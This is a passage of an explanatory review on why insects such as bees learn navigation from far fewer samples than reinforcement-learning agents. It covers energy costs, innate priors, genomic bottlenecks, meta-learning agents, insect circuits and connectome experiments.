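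### Whether fewer samples mean less energy

The energy a learner uses is the number of samples multiplied by the energy per sample, which varies widely on computers. DQN in the labyrinth and BBF on an Atari game both learned from 100,000 steps. DQN needed one minute on a GPU, or about 0.18 joules per step, whereas BBF needed six hours, or about 65 joules per step. BBF, which learned from images with heavy replay, therefore used 360 times as much energy for the same number of samples.

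Comparisons with people show the same thing. The DQN needed far more steps than a person to learn the labyrinth, but its GPU used only a quarter as much energy as a person's brain uses in the hour-long session. The person probably learned the route in less than an hour, so the brain and the GPU may have used about the same amount of energy to learn it. In the two hours of play that BBF gets on an Atari game, a person's brain would use 144,000 joules, about 1/45 of the energy that BBF's GPU uses.

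Engineers can therefore use extra samples to save energy when the samples come from a simulator. This is harder with a real robot. A robot that draws 100 watts and takes one step per second would use 250 billion joules over the 2.5 billion steps, more than 50 times as much as the simulated run used. Halving the number of steps would nearly halve the energy, unless the extra computing needed to do so used up the savings.

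A bee is in the same position as the real robot, because every extra learning flight uses about 12 joules, nearly all of it for flying, while a lasting memory probably takes a small fraction of a joule if bees are like flies. It makes sense for such an animal to form memories that take more energy if they save it extra flights. In animals, then, sample efficiency and energy efficiency mostly go together because moving takes a lot of energy, not because learning uses little energy per bit.

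## Innate priors as the explanation

Before its first flight, a bee has a compass, a way of judging distance and an urge to turn and look back at the hive, all without learning them. If innate priors explain the gap in sample efficiency between small animal brains and machine learning, a bee learns quickly because evolution has already provided most of what it needs to know.

### Zador's argument

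The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues for this view in roughly four steps:

1. Animals perform well with very little experience. A colt can walk within hours and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. A child would have to ask one question a second for nearly four months, without sleeping, to get the 10 million labelled examples on which one image-recognition system trained.
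2. Even a very clever learning method could not achieve so much in so little time, so animals must have many of their abilities from birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for example, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.
3. These abilities come from evolution, which is itself a search over an enormous number of lives. It works somewhat like reinforcement learning, with the number of offspring as the reward.
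4. A network that starts with random connection strengths has to get from its training both what an animal inherits and what an animal learns. A fair comparison therefore sets the agent's whole training against the animal's lineage plus its lifetime.

Zador also explains why evolution doesn't make everything innate. If two species end up equally capable, the one that is nearly competent at birth will outcompete the one that needs a month of learning. But an animal can't inherit facts that change from one generation to the next. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows, just as a bee has to learn where its hive is.

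On this accounting, the Habitat agent's billions of training steps correspond mostly to the bee's evolutionary history, and the gap in sample efficiency, as usually stated, disappears. The second step of this argument is the weakest, because Zador concedes that no known principle rules out a learning method far more powerful than today's. If animals had such a method, they would need less from evolution.

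### What fish and ants can do untaught

Zebrafish larvae turn and swim with a moving background, which keeps them in place in a stream. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested whether this response depends on experience. At six days old, larvae raised in total darkness turned the correct way 94.9 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent on their first trial. Normally raised larvae turned the correct way 96.7 per cent of the time.

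The researchers then raised larvae in an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. The block lasted from 36 hours after fertilization until the test on day six, which covers the period when the visual system forms. It also stopped the waves of spontaneous activity that normally cross the retina. In the first hour after the researchers removed the drug, the fish turned correctly 55 per cent of the time. This rose to 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day.

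Two pieces of evidence suggest that the drug was wearing off during those hours, rather than that the fish were learning. The researchers kept the fish in the dark between tests, so the fish saw very little. Brain imaging of three fish also showed that neurons had their normal preference for leftward or rightward motion as soon as they began to respond. If experience were tuning the neurons, they should have responded to everything first and become selective later.

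The experiment has limits. The drugged fish had hunched backs and swam less than half as often as normal ones, and the drug did not block every form of chemical signalling between neurons. The response is also a reflex. The study shows that a working visual circuit can form without experience, but not that such a circuit helps a fish learn a place faster.

When ants learn to navigate, they build on an innate response. In *Impact of central complex lesions on innate and learnt visual navigation*, Buehlmann, Dell-Cronin and colleagues (2023) released wood ants in a white arena with one black rectangle on the wall. Ants new to the arena headed for the rectangle. Other ants made about ten training runs, in groups, to a drop of sugar 30 degrees to the right of the rectangle, and learned to head for the sugar instead.

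After damage to the central complex, untrained ants still headed for the rectangle, but trained ants lost the learned direction and partly went back to their innate one. The researchers didn't check afterwards exactly where the damage was.

Goulard, Buehlmann and colleagues (2021), in *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance*, built a computer model in which one steering circuit produces both the innate and the learned behaviour. A reward signal tells the circuit when it is facing a good direction. The signal can come from a built-in attraction to landmarks or from the mushroom bodies, when they recognise a view. Learning then only has to change which direction counts as good. An ant choosing among 36 directions, 10 degrees apart, needs log₂36, or about 5.2, bits of information, far less than it would need to learn to see, walk and steer.

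Lu and Webb's insect-inspired agent likewise owed most of its success in Habitat to hand-written rules.

### What people lose without familiar meaning

An insect's priors are hard to remove, but researchers can make a person's priors useless. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues gave people a simple game without instructions, in which a robot had to climb ladders and avoid hazards to reach a princess. Forty players finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty, who saw meaningless textures in place of the pictures, needed about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. An RL agent with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million actions for either version.

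Removing the familiar pictures cut the gap between people and the agent from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. A large gap remained, but the players still knew that games have goals, that things fall down and that the left arrow key usually moves a character left.

Dubey and colleagues then hid one type of knowledge at a time in a larger game, with 120 new players for each version. No RL agent they tried could solve this game.

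| What players could no longer rely on | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| How ladders work | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| What objects mean (a key opens a door) | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces they can walk on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects' meanings, swapped so that hazards look like treats | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Things that look alike behaving alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
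| Which parts of the picture are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Objects, meanings, surfaces and similarity, all at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

With all four types of visual knowledge hidden, people took eleven times as long and explored almost at random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going. The most general knowledge mattered most. Players did better when they didn't know what a key was for than when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects.

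However, this is evidence for priors in general, not for innate ones. Dubey and colleagues cite infant studies suggesting that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. People also have to learn what a ladder is. Much of the players' advantage came from years of earlier experience, so in Zador's terms it counts as lifetime learning.

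Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people missed hidden rewards because they went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Whether a genome can hold the prior

If evolution supplies the prior, it has to fit into the genome. The simplest way to store a brain would be a list of its connections. A bee has about a million neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂1,000,000, or about 20 bits. For a billion connections, the list is

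1,000,000,000 × 20 bits = 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes.

The honeybee genome has roughly 240 million bases. Each base is one of four letters and so holds at most 2 bits, which limits the genome to 480 million bits, or 60 megabytes. A list of the connections in the bee's brain would be about 42 times too long to fit, even if it left out the strength of each connection and the genome encoded nothing else.

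The mismatch between genome and wiring depends on the size of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections takes about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. Zador calculates that listing the human brain's 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. The bee is much closer to the worm than to people, but its genome is still too small to hold a list of its brain's connections.

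The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Rules can also refer to types of neuron instead of individual neurons. The male fruit fly's neurons fall into 11,691 types, and a table with one yes-or-no entry for every ordered pair of types would take 137 million bits, or about 17 megabytes. If bees had a similar number of types, such a table would easily fit in their genome.

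The bee's genome, at sixty megabytes, could also hold a very useful prior. The sample bound gives about 7 samples per bit for a 10 per cent error rate, so even 1 per cent of the genome could replace some 33 million samples if every bit were relevant to the task. This shows that the genome has room for such a prior, but it isn't evidence that the genome contains one.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

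In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Zador and three colleagues (Shuvaev et al., 2024) used two artificial networks to test whether short rules can encode a skill. A large network performs the task, and a small one, which represents the genome, generates the large network's connection strengths. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

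Training alternates between the two:

1. The large network trains briefly on the task.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the large network's new connection strengths as well as it can.
3. The small network generates a fresh set of strengths, which become the large network's starting point for the next round.

The small network has too few adjustable numbers to memorise every connection in the large one, so it can only succeed by finding regularities. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. A generated large network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent after full training and 10 per cent by chance. With 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79 per cent. On the harder task of sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network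 compressed 92-fold sorted 76 per cent correctly before training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. Networks for the video game BeamRider played almost as well as fully trained ones from their first game, even with about 3,500-fold compression. A network controlling a simulated running animal was harder to compress, and Shuvaev and colleagues highlight a 4.9-fold reduction. With the compressed network, the animal ran normally, whereas with uncompressed networks it often learned to slide on its chin or back. When the researchers increased the simulated gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted faster because it did not have to unlearn sliding.

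But compression mostly gave the networks a better start rather than making them learn faster. The compressed photograph networks improved at the same rate as networks that began from random strengths, but started further along the same curve. Starting strengths compressed from digits did not help networks recognise clothes, and those networks learned somewhat more slowly than ones that began from random strengths. Compression did help with a closely related task. When the researchers transferred only the first layer of a photograph network to a network learning to read house numbers, that network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data with the compressed layer and 4.8 with the uncompressed layer.

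These experiments also make evolving a skill look easier than it is. After each round, the small network receives the large network's learned connection strengths, as if a bee's memories could rewrite the genes it passes on. Real genes change only through mutation and selection. The results show that short rules can encode a skill, but not that natural selection could find those rules.

### Agents trained to adapt

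A bee must learn new places quickly, so innate skills alone are not enough. The closest artificial counterpart is meta-learning, which trains a system over many tasks. The best-known large example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

AdA sees a simulated three-dimensional world through a first-person camera. In a typical task, certain objects turn into others when they touch, and the agent has to find out which combination produces the object it needs. Some or all of these rules are hidden. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, and then the world resets. The agent's connection strengths no longer change after training, so it holds whatever it learns about a new task in its memory, which carries over from one trial to the next.

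DeepMind trained AdA for 100 billion steps, 40 times as many as the longest Habitat run, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. At the agent's pace of 7.5 steps a second, that is about 420 years of continuous play. A curriculum kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. When DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that were not in the pool, it improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of them. On 30 further hand-designed tasks, AdA's scores rose about as steeply from trial to trial as those of human players, although the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

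AdA went through a very long outer search and then learned very quickly, as Zador's argument implies. Thirteen trials come to at most 3,900 steps, so AdA's training was at least 25 million times as long as its test. On the test alone, AdA would seem about as sample-efficient as a person.

The range of training tasks limited this ability. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. AdA failed a task that required using one object to push another, which almost never occurred in training. The version trained on up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, while one with a longer memory, trained on up to 24, kept improving for longer. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that AdA, like most agents of its type, needs observations in the same format on every task. The network's design also mattered,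 because a simple recurrent network with the same training failed to adapt.

Later work has brought meta-learning closer to what a bee does. In *ReLIC* (2024), an agent uses its camera view to search for a series of objects in one simulated house. The objects are in random places, so the agent can't succeed by guessing that a mug will be in the kitchen. It has to remember what it saw on earlier searches, and can draw on up to 64,000 steps of them. It outperformed earlier agents. A bee also learns one landscape over successive trips, though in far fewer trips.

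Fang and Rajan also tested the transformer that handled the mouse labyrinth on small grids with a hidden reward, modelled loosely on the water maze. The transformer performed almost optimally once its record of earlier moves included a single reward. It took a short cut in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices, and the short cut often crossed squares that did not appear in the record. All the grids had the same layout, so meta-training had already taught the transformer how the squares fit together.

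By 2026, meta-trained agents could also handle types of task that were absent from their training. The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) succeeded more than half of the time on robot-arm tasks from unfamiliar families. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on five games, including Minesweeper and blackjack, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three attempts at the same puzzle. They then put it in mazes, which were not part of this training, and let it see only the squares next to it.

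On its third attempt at a maze, the model succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the original model and 45 per cent for one trained on the same games one attempt at a time, so much of the gain over the original model came from ordinary practice at games. But after failing twice, the model was more likely than either of the others to try squares it had not visited, which suggests that it had learned something about how to explore. The mazes were small, with a limit of nine moves per attempt.

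### Why evolution is not simply a training run

These agents show that long training can produce quick learning, but not that evolution did the same for bees or that its contribution was comparable in size. Selection can pass on very little information in each generation. Suppose, for illustration, that one young queen in eight founds a colony that reproduces, which conveys log₂8, or 3 bits. In the simplest accounting, 100 million generations would add up to 300 million bits, less than the bee's genome can hold. Mixing the genes of two parents can raise this limit, but selection also has to remove harmful mutations and shape every other part of the animal.

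All the flights that a colony's foragers make in a year affect the next generation only through the colony's survival and reproduction. The Habitat agent's training repeatedly adjusts millions of connection strengths directly and rewards the agent for every step in the right direction. Counting each ancestral flight as a training sample would therefore greatly exaggerate how much it contributed to evolution. There is no way to convert generations into training steps, so nobody can say whether 2.5 billion steps amount to more or less than the evolution behind a bee's inherited abilities. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, attempts to imitate evolution on computers have not yielded a systematic way to discover powerful network designs.

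Zador also notes that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy all or most of its connections, while an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. He suspects that this limit favours general wiring rules over detailed knowledge. A bee's inheritance may therefore be more like a short program for building a good learner than a trained Habitat agent.

The other objection is that a bee that finds its way home after one flight has still learned something. In Degen and colleagues' tests, none of the bees that had never flown got home, but most did after one flight, and their genes could not have encoded the hive's location. Zador accepts this and points to young rats, which form a neural map the first time they leave the nest. The ability to make maps is therefore innate, but the map itself depends on the place.

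Innate priors can therefore explain the bee's speed only if evolution supplied an efficient way to learn places. The evidence for that is indirect. The zebrafish study concerns a reflex, and Dubey and colleagues' players had learned much of what helped them. The genomic bottleneck experiments mostly improved initial performance, not the speed of learning. The meta-trained agents provide the closest evidence, but their designers gave them memories that store thousands of steps exactly or almost exactly, and nobody has shown that a bee's brain does this.

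## Brain architecture as the explanation

If architecture explains the gap in sample efficiency, an insect's circuits learn more from each experience than a standard network would with the same priors and experience. The two circuits that best support this explanation are the mushroom body, which may let an insect store a view after a single look, and the central complex, which gives it a sense of direction before it has learned anything.

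### How a sparse code keeps memories apart

In *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016) modelled the mushroom body of a desert ant and tested the model on real routes. They had tracked 15 ants walking about 8 metres between a feeder and their nest, through clumps of grass. They rebuilt the site in a computer and calculated what each ant would have seen from one centimetre above the ground. They reduced each view to 360 pixels to match the ants' blurry vision.

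In the model, each pixel drives one input neuron. Each of 20,000 Kenyon cells receives signals from ten input neurons, picked at random, and fires only if several of the ten are active at once. As a result, only about 200 Kenyon cells, or 1 per cent, respond to any one view. All the Kenyon cells connect to a single output neuron, through connections that start out strong. When a reward signal arrives, the connections from the cells that have just fired weaken almost to zero. The same view then produces little or no output, while an unfamiliar view still produces a strong one. To retrace a route, the simulated ant scans from side to side, takes a 10-centimetre step in the direction that looks most familiar, and repeats. The reward represents the ant's sense that it is getting closer to home, which path integration can provide.

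The number of views that such a memory can hold depends on how many cells respond to each one. Suppose that a fraction *p* of *N* cells responds to each view, and that the views are unrelated. After *m* views, any one connection is still strong with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. A new view looks familiar by mistake if none of the cells that respond to it has a strong connection left. The probability of this is

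*P* = (1 − *p*(1 − *p*)^*m*)^*N*

An 8-metre route with a view every 10 centimetres contains 80 views. If 1 per cent of the cells respond to each view (*p* = 0.01), 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, of the connections are still strong at the end of the route. A new view activates about 200 cells, about 90 of which still have strong connections, so the output neuron fires. If 10 per cent of the cells responded to each view, only 0.9^80, or 0.02 per cent, of the connections would still be strong. A new view would then activate 2,000 cells, of which fewer than one on average would have a strong connection. About 65 per cent of new views would look familiar, too many for the ant to find its way.

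The table shows how many views 20,000 cells can store before the ant mistakes more than 1 per cent of new views for familiar ones. The figure of 375 comes from Ardin and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Cells responding to each view | Views stored |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (50%) | 11 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 58 |
| 200 (1%) | 375 |
| 20 (0.1%) | about 1,470 |

With a view every 10 centimetres, 375 views cover 37.5 metres of route. In open country, where the scene changes more slowly, an ant could space its views more widely and cover hundreds of metres. A code can also be too sparse. If only two cells responded to the average view, about one view in seven would activate no cells and would look familiar before the ant had learned anything.

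Extra neurons increase storage much less than sparseness does. If all of the roughly 340,000 neurons in a bee's mushroom bodies were Kenyon cells and 1 per cent responded to each view, the bee could store about 660 views. That is less than twice as many as the ant can store, though the bee would have 17 times as many cells. If only 200 of the bee's cells responded to each view, it could store about 6,400.

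Real views resemble one another more than the formula assumes, so Ardin and colleagues also trained the model on 1,200 views from all 15 routes. Its output was noisy, but on average it still distinguished stored views from new ones. On single routes, they counted an error each time the simulated ant strayed more than 20 centimetres from the route, then put it back. The model made 2.6 errors per route, compared with 18.7 for random steps and 1.1 for a program that stored a route's 80 images exactly and compared each with the current view. The light and plants never changed in the simulation, so a real ant has a harder task.

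The program with a perfect memory also learned each view from one exposure, as any computer with enough storage can, so the sparse code doesn't reduce the number of views an ant needs. It makes one-shot learning practical for a small brain, which gets its answer from a single pass through the circuit instead of comparing the scene with every stored image. The sparse code also keeps memories from overlapping much, so one large change to the connections does little harm to other memories. In conventional networks, most connections contribute to every answer, and a large change for one example would disturb what the network had learned from others. Engineers therefore train these networks with many small changes.

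This advantage comes from having many Kenyon cells, few of which respond at once, and from learning in only one layer of connections. It doesn't depend on precise wiring, since the model's Kenyon cells sample their inputs at random. Engineers can easily copy these features, and Lu and Webb's agent already encodes its inputs in a similar way.

### A ring that holds the heading

Headings are awkward to learn as ordinary numbers, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. The fly's compass neurons avoid this problem by forming a ring, in which neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring headings. Active neurons excite their neighbours and, through other neurons, suppress the rest of the ring, so a single bump of activity stays in place. When the fly turns, neurons that receive signals about its movement excite the next part of the ring, and the bump moves. Theorists call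 this kind of circuit a ring attractor, and Hulse and colleagues found that the fly's wiring closely resembles the theoretical design. Separate pathways bring visual and touch signals to the compass neurons, so the bump can line up with outside cues.

Hulse and colleagues also found connections that seem suited to turning the bump into a smooth wave around the ring. Such a wave can represent a vector, with its height as the length and the position of its peak as the direction. Adding two waves neuron by neuron then adds the vectors. For the ant that walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north, let *θ* be the direction that each neuron stands for, measured anticlockwise from east:

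30 cos *θ* + 40 cos(*θ* − 90°) ≈ 50 cos(*θ* − 53°)

The sum is a wave with a height of 50 and its peak at 53 degrees, which give the ant's distance and direction from the nest. Shifting the wave halfway round the ring gives the direction home. The fly's central complex contains many neuron types whose connections jump a fixed distance around the ring, as this calculation would require. Hulse and colleagues inferred these functions from the wiring and did not test them in living flies.

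An animal born with this circuit doesn't have to learn that turns add up, that a full circle leads back to the starting direction, or how to combine the legs of a journey. Wijmans and colleagues' Habitat agent did poorly without position and heading signals, which suggests that being born with the circuit greatly reduces the experience an animal needs. But the agent normally got those signals from perfect simulated sensors, so the comparison shows how much the information helps, not how much the ring does.

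### An insect-like controller against standard networks

In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) tested whether copying the layout of these circuits helps an agent learn. The controller has a heading module of 32 units, whose connections start out arranged in a ring, and a memory of 512 units, in which only the 32 most active respond. A command module combines their signals and directs four small controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. A final module sets how much each of the four contributes to the next movement.

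The agent has to reach food in a flat simulated world without hitting obstacles or letting a predator get close. It receives ten numbers at each step, including the directions of the food, the nearest obstacle and the predator, so it doesn't have to learn to see. Staples compared it with two standard networks of similar size. One was a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, and the other was a recurrent network called a GRU, which does. All three trained with PPO for 75 updates, and each update used 256 steps from each of 16 copies of the simulation:

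75 × 16 × 256 = 307,200 steps

| Network | Mean return over six training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired | −2,799 | 964 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | −3,778 | 628 |
| Feedforward | −4,728 | 773 |

The return is the total reward in one attempt, and values closer to zero are better. The insect-inspired controller beat the recurrent network by 979 points, about one standard deviation of its own scores. By Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so six runs aren't enough to be confident that the controller is better. Its lead over the feedforward network is clearer but means less, because that network's training had become unstable.

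None of the three networks had learned the task well. An agent loses at least 25 points for each step on which the predator is very close, and gains only 10 for reaching the food. A return of −2,799 therefore means that the predator was very close for roughly 100 of the at most 256 steps in an attempt. A separate experiment with three runs per network gave returns of −515, −987 and −2,880, in the same order. The insect-inspired controller again scored highest, but its score differed between the two experiments by more than twice its lead over the recurrent network.

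Staples also didn't test a controller with scrambled modules, which would have the same number and size of parts but not the ring, the sparse memory or the insect-like links between them. That control would show whether the insect layout helped or any division into parts would have done as well. The insect-inspired controller had extra training terms that encouraged economical commands and decisive choices between its four small controllers. It learned through PPO's gradual adjustments, so the experiment tested an insect's layout without its one-shot learning rule.

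### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Connectomes allow a stricter test, because researchers can shuffle the real wiring and see whether performance drops. They usually do this by picking two connections, from A to B and from C to D, and swapping their ends so that A connects to D and C to B. After many swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before, but the specific pattern of connections is gone. If the real wiring does better than the shuffled version, the pattern matters.

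The results for perception are negative. Dhiman's fly-wired network lost its advantage at judging motion once the comparison was fair. Dhiman also tested five shuffled versions of the network, with three random starting points each. The average difference in error between the fly-wired and shuffled networks was about a quarter of the variation between runs.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Yad trained a network with the wiring of 434 neurons from the male fly's compass circuit. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 shuffled versions, which could easily be chance. When the network also had to keep track of turns, all 30 shuffled versions did better than the real wiring, which was only slightly better than ignoring the turns. This second test may have been unfair to the fly's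 circuit, because it gave the same turning signal to every neuron that shifts the bump of activity. In the fly, signals about its own movement may affect the left and right halves of the circuit separately.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a network wired like the fly's brain controlled movement better than a version with shuffled wiring. The fly-wired network learned to copy an expert's walking, then practised by reinforcement learning. Its advantage was largest on the hardest task, walking while turning fast. The shuffled version's connections all had equal strength, while the fly-wired network used the fly's synapse counts, but the real wiring still did better without the counts. The expert was a conventional network, so generic wiring can also learn to walk.

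Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, used no training. They simulated about 10,000 leg-control neurons from each of two male flies, with synapse counts as fixed connection strengths. They adjusted only three overall settings, stimulated the two neurons that start forward walking in real flies, and recorded the motor neurons. Walking requires both rhythm and opposing muscles that take turns. Many networks with shuffled connections produced stronger rhythms than the real wiring, but none alternated opposing muscles as well. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent, an arrangement that no shuffled network had. When the researchers exchanged inputs between the neurons of opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared.

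Cho and colleagues also tested their network on simple language, and there they found the largest advantage on any task that flies never face. The network received simulated signals from a fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg and then weak movement on another, and had to match descriptions to the order of events. Every network trained on the same four million symbols, so the scores measure how much each learned from equal data.

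| Test | Training | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging motion | 5 updates | Error of 0.516 | 0.517 | Dhiman |
| Holding a heading | 2,000 updates | Error of 1.7° | 24 of 30 did worse | *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* |
| Walking while turning fast | Imitation, then RL | Error of 8.3° | 13.6° | *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* |
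| Alternating opposing muscles (1 is perfect) | None | 0.31 and 0.17 | At most 0.15 and 0.08 | Guan and colleagues |
| Matching sentences to events | 4 million symbols | 71% correct | 47% on average; best 59% | Cho and colleagues |

It isn't clear which feature of the wiring produced the language result. About 30 per cent of the real connections run in both directions, compared with 0.5 per cent after shuffling, so two-way connections may help whatever the rest of the pattern. Cho and colleagues suggest using shuffles that preserve them. Guan and colleagues included some such shuffles for one of their two flies, and the real wiring still did better. The benefit also depends on the task. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, mentions a study that found no consistent advantage for the fly's wiring at hashing, or turning data into short codes.

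The evidence from robot navigation is weaker. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) combines fly-brain wiring with a laser range finder in a robot controller. The controller performed better than conventional vision networks when it lost vision completely or met unfamiliar textures, and it used about a third to a fifth as many arithmetic operations per step. One of the conventional networks did better when only the left camera failed. These results concern robustness and compute, not the amount of experience needed, and a comparison with conventional networks can't show whether the specific wiring matters.

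### The male fly map and the game demonstrations

The male fly connectome made such experiments popular outside laboratories. Its makers released the finished version in June 2026 and published the paper in *Cell* on 3 September. According to Janelia, the American research campus that led the work with Google and others, all earlier maps of fruit fly brains came from females. Because the male map includes the nerve cord, a simulated brain can send signals to a simulated body. Within days of the paper, developers were posting videos of simulated fly brains playing video games.

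Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not the strength or speed of each connection, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Before a connectome can play a game, a developer has to fill in these values and choose which neurons receive the picture and which control the buttons. Any of these steps can involve training.

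The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others, and it makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible network on top of the connectome or retrain the connections themselves, so it is unclear what the fly's wiring contributes. Gizmodo (2026) reports that the developer Alex Wormuth stimulates sensory neurons with each frame of the shooting game Doom and translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In another developer's Super Mario 64 video, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) comments on a simulation of the male connectome that did not improve with play.

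The company Eon Systems went further and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, which controlled a virtual body. By the company's own description, a few chosen neurons set the virtual fly's steering and speed. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body. In response, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team trained the wiring of a nematode worm to control a virtual fly's body, The Transmitter reports. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the trained parts.

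The wiring alone produces much simpler behaviour. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly connectome, giving every neuron the same properties, setting connection strengths from synapse counts and adjusting a single overall constant. According to Mineault, this was enough to produce simple behaviours, such as a response to sugar. These responses are innate, like the alternating activity of the leg muscles. A game demonstration would be evidence about sample efficiency only if the fly's wiring learned the game in fewer steps than a shuffled copy with the same add-ons.

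### Generic networks that learn to behave like insects

Reinforcement learning can also produce insect-like behaviour in networks with no insect wiring. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained a standard recurrent network of 512 units in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The network controls an agent that sees only the nearby squares and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The researchers tested the network in new landscapes with its connection strengths fixed.

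The agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point, much as bees and ants do, and then went straight back to food patches it had found. It preferred patches where it had met fewer predators. The network had no built-in map or planning step, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from the network's activity. Much smaller networks did worse, and so did a network without memory. Removing 90 per cent of the connections during training did not reduce performance.

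In *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking*, simulated walking and flying agents learned to follow a smell to its source. When walkers lost the trail, they paused and searched nearby, while fliers made broad turns until they found it again. These differences came from how the agents moved, so some behaviour that seems to come from special wiring may come from the body and the task.

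These agents show that insect circuits aren't necessary for insect-like behaviour, but not that generic networks can learn it as quickly. Early in training, the ForageWorld agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. They began to travel farther and trade off food against water only after about 20,000 PPO updates. Staples stopped after 75 updates, although the tasks and update sizes differ.

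The ForageWorld agents also had help with geometry. The landscape always kept the same orientation, which gave them a constant reference for direction. During training they also had to predict their own position, and the simulator corrected their predictions. Without this training, Simmons-Edler and colleagues could no longer read the agent's position from its network activity, and its performance fell in large landscapes but not in small ones. An insect gets similar help from its central complex, without a simulator to correct it.

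## Richer and better-chosen experience as the explanation

On its first learning flight, a bee sees thousands of views, decides for itself where to look and always has a rough idea of which way home is. An untrained agent wanders at random and seldom finds out whether it did well. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the two learn from, not from how they learn. Four things could make an animal's few trials worth more than an agent's many:

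- Animals get a dense stream of information through several senses during each trial.
- They move in ways that make the learning problem easier.
- They generate their own teaching signals, so they don't have to wait for a reward.
- They may go on learning from an experience afterwards, while they rest.

If this explanation is right, an ordinary artificial network should also learn quickly from bee-like experience. A drone built in the Netherlands comes close to testing this prediction.

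### How learning flights work

Naturalists first described these flights in the 1860s. Collett and Hempel de Ibarra (2023), in *An 'instinct for learning'*, recount how Henry Bates watched a wasp leave its nest in the Amazon and guessed that it was memorising the place. Niko Tinbergen later tested the idea by putting a ring of pine cones round a wasp's nest and moving the ring while the wasp was away. When the wasp returned, it searched for its nest inside the moved ring.

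Video has since shown how the flights are organised. A *Cerceris* wasp turns to face its nest, then flies in arcs, alternately clockwise and anticlockwise, that grow wider and higher until they trace a cone. At the end of each arc, the nest is about 30 degrees to the left or right of the middle of the wasp's view. When a returning wasp meets one of these views again, it can tell whether to go left or right, and so works its way down the cone. Bumblebees first stay within 5 or 6 centimetres of the nest hole for several seconds, then fly loops that carry them away and back. The zigzags of their return flight closely resemble the parts of the loops in which they approached the nest. The insects' movements on departure therefore give them the views they will need on the way home.

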